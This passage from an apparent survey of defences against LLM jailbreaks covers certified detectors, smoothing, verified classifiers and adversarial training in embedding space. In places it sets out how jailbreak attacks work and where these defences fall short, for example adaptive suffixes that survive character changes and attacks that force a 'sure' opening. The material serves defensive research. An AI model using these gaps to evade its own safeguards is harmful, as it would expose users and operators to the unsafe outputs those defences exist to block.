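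Masking has the same limit. With three such tokens and β = 0.1, one copy in 1,000 hides all of them, so even a detector that makes no mistakes on individual copies flags at most 99.9% of copies. The guaranteed average is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009 after two replacements, which is far above τ, and zero after three. Radii of about two are therefore close to the best possible for these requests, which are only about 16 tokens long.

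Longer prompts widen the gap. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the estimated limit rose to 14.60 replacements, while masking with β = 0.25 certified an average of 6.84 for Llama-3-8B. Masking could never certify more than seven at this setting, because 0.25^8 is below τ. No proof could do better given only the detector's average score on the original prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the detector's scores on several related prompts.

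They also certified Llama-3-8B for changes near the end of a prompt. They kept the first ten tokens fixed, appended 20 copies of a padding string and applied the noise to everything after the first ten tokens. With β = 0.25, the average radius was 6.57 tokens for masking and 6.41 for random tokens. These figures count replacements within the padded text, so they don't mean the detector withstands every six-token suffix, and they can't be compared with the suffix lengths in erase-and-check.

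Because the threshold is so low, the program has to run the detector tens of thousands of times on every prompt to tell whether it flags more than one masked copy in 22,000. The low threshold can also cause false alarms, since the program would reject a harmless prompt if the detector wrongly flagged one masked copy in 10,000. Chen and colleagues chose τ using harmless prompts from a benchmark, but they warn that this doesn't give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

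### Why generation is harder to certify than detection

Chen and colleagues describe how the same bound could apply to the generator. A judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the average is then the probability that the model responds safely to a random copy. They expect practical certificates of this kind to be difficult. A detector can compare a small average with an even smaller threshold, but a generator must respond safely nearly every time. With β = 0.1, replacing one token reduces the guaranteed probability of a safe response to at most 10%. A 99% guarantee would require masking at least 99% of the tokens, which would leave the model almost nothing to answer.

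They also consider certifying that the response doesn't begin with "sure", because many attacks are designed to force that opening. This property is much narrower and doesn't cover attacks designed to force a different opening.

SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that changing a certain number of characters in an adversarial suffix always makes the attack fail. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability, which is more plausible for real suffixes. The certificate still covers only attacks that are likely to fail when characters are changed, whereas erase-and-check covers every suffix up to a given length. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for suffixes that still work after characters are changed.

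Other recent certificates address different parts of the problem. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies random noise only to the user's text and keeps the developer's instructions and the chat format fixed. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates against random changes to prompts, which are easier to withstand than the worst change an attacker can find. It leaves long answers to future work. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies generated text, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data instead of the prompt.

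### A verified classifier on a frozen encoder

Proposed laws would require a chatbot to say that it isn't human when a user asks, however the user words the question. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies a classifier that recognises such questions. A pre-trained Transformer, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into one vector, and its weights stay fixed. A small network with about 10,000 parameters then labels the vector, and only this network needs a proof.

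At this size, a program can avoid the looseness of interval bounds. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so the program can split the problem into cases where the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, and solve each case exactly. Casadio and colleagues use Marabou, a verifier that works this way. Given enough time, it either proves that every vector in a region gets the right label or finds one that doesn't.

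The difficulty is choosing the region. A common choice is a small ball or cube around the vector of a known sentence. Most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so a small region may contain only the sentence it was built around. The proof is then correct but covers no other wording. A larger region contains more sentences but is harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and sentences the embedding gap.

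One method builds regions of sentence vectors from altered sentences. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", a program makes variants through changes such as deleting, repeating or reordering words, or changing the verb. It computes the variants' vectors, rotates the axes so that a box will fit them more closely, and draws the box around them. Other variants come from language models that rephrase the whole sentence, so the method can include paraphrases that no word list covers.

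These boxes were easier to verify than balls and cubes and contained more unseen variants, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Casadio and colleagues also trained the small network on the worst points that a gradient search found inside the boxes, which made it easier to verify than ordinary adversarial training or data augmentation did.

The guarantee still differs from an IBP certificate, which covers every combination of substitutions because the proof runs through the whole model. Here the proof excludes the frozen encoder. If one variant changes the third word and another changes the fifth, both vectors lie inside the box, but the vector for the sentence with both changes may lie outside it. Running the classifier on the listed variants would give the same information about them as the proof, so the proof helps only with unlisted sentences whose vectors happen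 to fall inside the box.

A box can also contain sentences it shouldn't. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about being human. If the encoder places that sentence inside the box, a verified classifier will label it wrongly. Nobody can inspect a box for such sentences directly, because the encoder can't be run backwards from a vector to a sentence.

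### Model size

According to the survey by Casadio and colleagues, deterministic bounds scale to Transformers with about a million parameters, and randomised smoothing to models with about a billion. TinyBERT, the largest Transformer verified with linear bounds since then, has far fewer than a billion parameters. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes interval bounds and linear relaxation as infeasible for complex architectures because they take too much time and memory. No IBP-based certificate appears to have been published for a model with a billion or more parameters.

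Robust encodings have no such limit in principle, but RobEn and SEM were tested only on models up to BERT. An encoding could help with generation. If two spellings of a prompt had the same encoding, any given response would be equally likely for both, so the guarantee would not require defining a correct answer. However, the encoder would erase distinctions that matter in names, numbers and program code, and an appended suffix would still change the encoding.

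### Adversarial training in embedding space

Adversarial training changes the generator itself and gives no proof. For a language model, the inner search looks for a prompt that makes a harmful response more likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse. Searching over real tokens at every training step is usually too expensive. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, move the tokens' vectors instead:

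find the δ, with size at most ε, that maximises log P(harmful response | vectors of the prompt + δ)

"Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks" reports that attacking a model by changing its token vectors is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over tokens. Its algorithm, CAT, combines a loss on these attacks with a loss on ordinary, useful conversations, because a model trained only to resist attacks could become less helpful. A variant called CAPO needs no separate data for usefulness. Both resemble FreeLB, which had changed token vectors during training to make BERT more accurate.

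Xhonneux and colleagues found that this training can help against attacks that use real prompts, even though the altered vectors usually match no real prompt. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers an explanation based on simplified Transformers with linear attention. In that model, a bound on the error under token-level attacks falls as training allows larger changes to the vectors. The bound helps explain why the training tends to work, but it doesn't certify any real chat model.

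*MixAT* (2025) adds some attacks made of real tokens to training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this improves robustness while taking about as long as CAT or CAPO. The same paper cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of that length, so training on short attacks may be enough to protect against much longer ones.

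Latent adversarial training moves the activations inside the model instead of the input vectors. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that training on later activations may cause more lasting changes because they represent concepts more abstractly. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), however, latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce the model's usefulness. The paper proposes training on statements about personality traits instead of harmful requests, and claims comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by not updating every weight, but tests the method only on language models used as classifiers.

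All these methods add computation during training, but the finished model still answers each prompt in one ordinary run, whereas erase-and-check and smoothing require extra computation for every prompt. Adversarial training may also help against paraphrases and other attacks outside any certified set, and a developer can combine it with a certified filter. But it requires access to the weights, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves.

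Researchers usually evaluate a language model's robustness by running a selection of attacks and counting how many succeed. The 2026 paper on in-context learning, for example, used six models and six jailbreak attacks. Such results are equivalent to attack accuracy for a classifier. Stronger tests adapted to a particular defence have often lowered its originally reported scores.

Counting successes is also less certain than for classifiers, because someone has to decide whether a response is harmful. In their attack tests, Chen and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, so a response that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway can count as a success for the defence.
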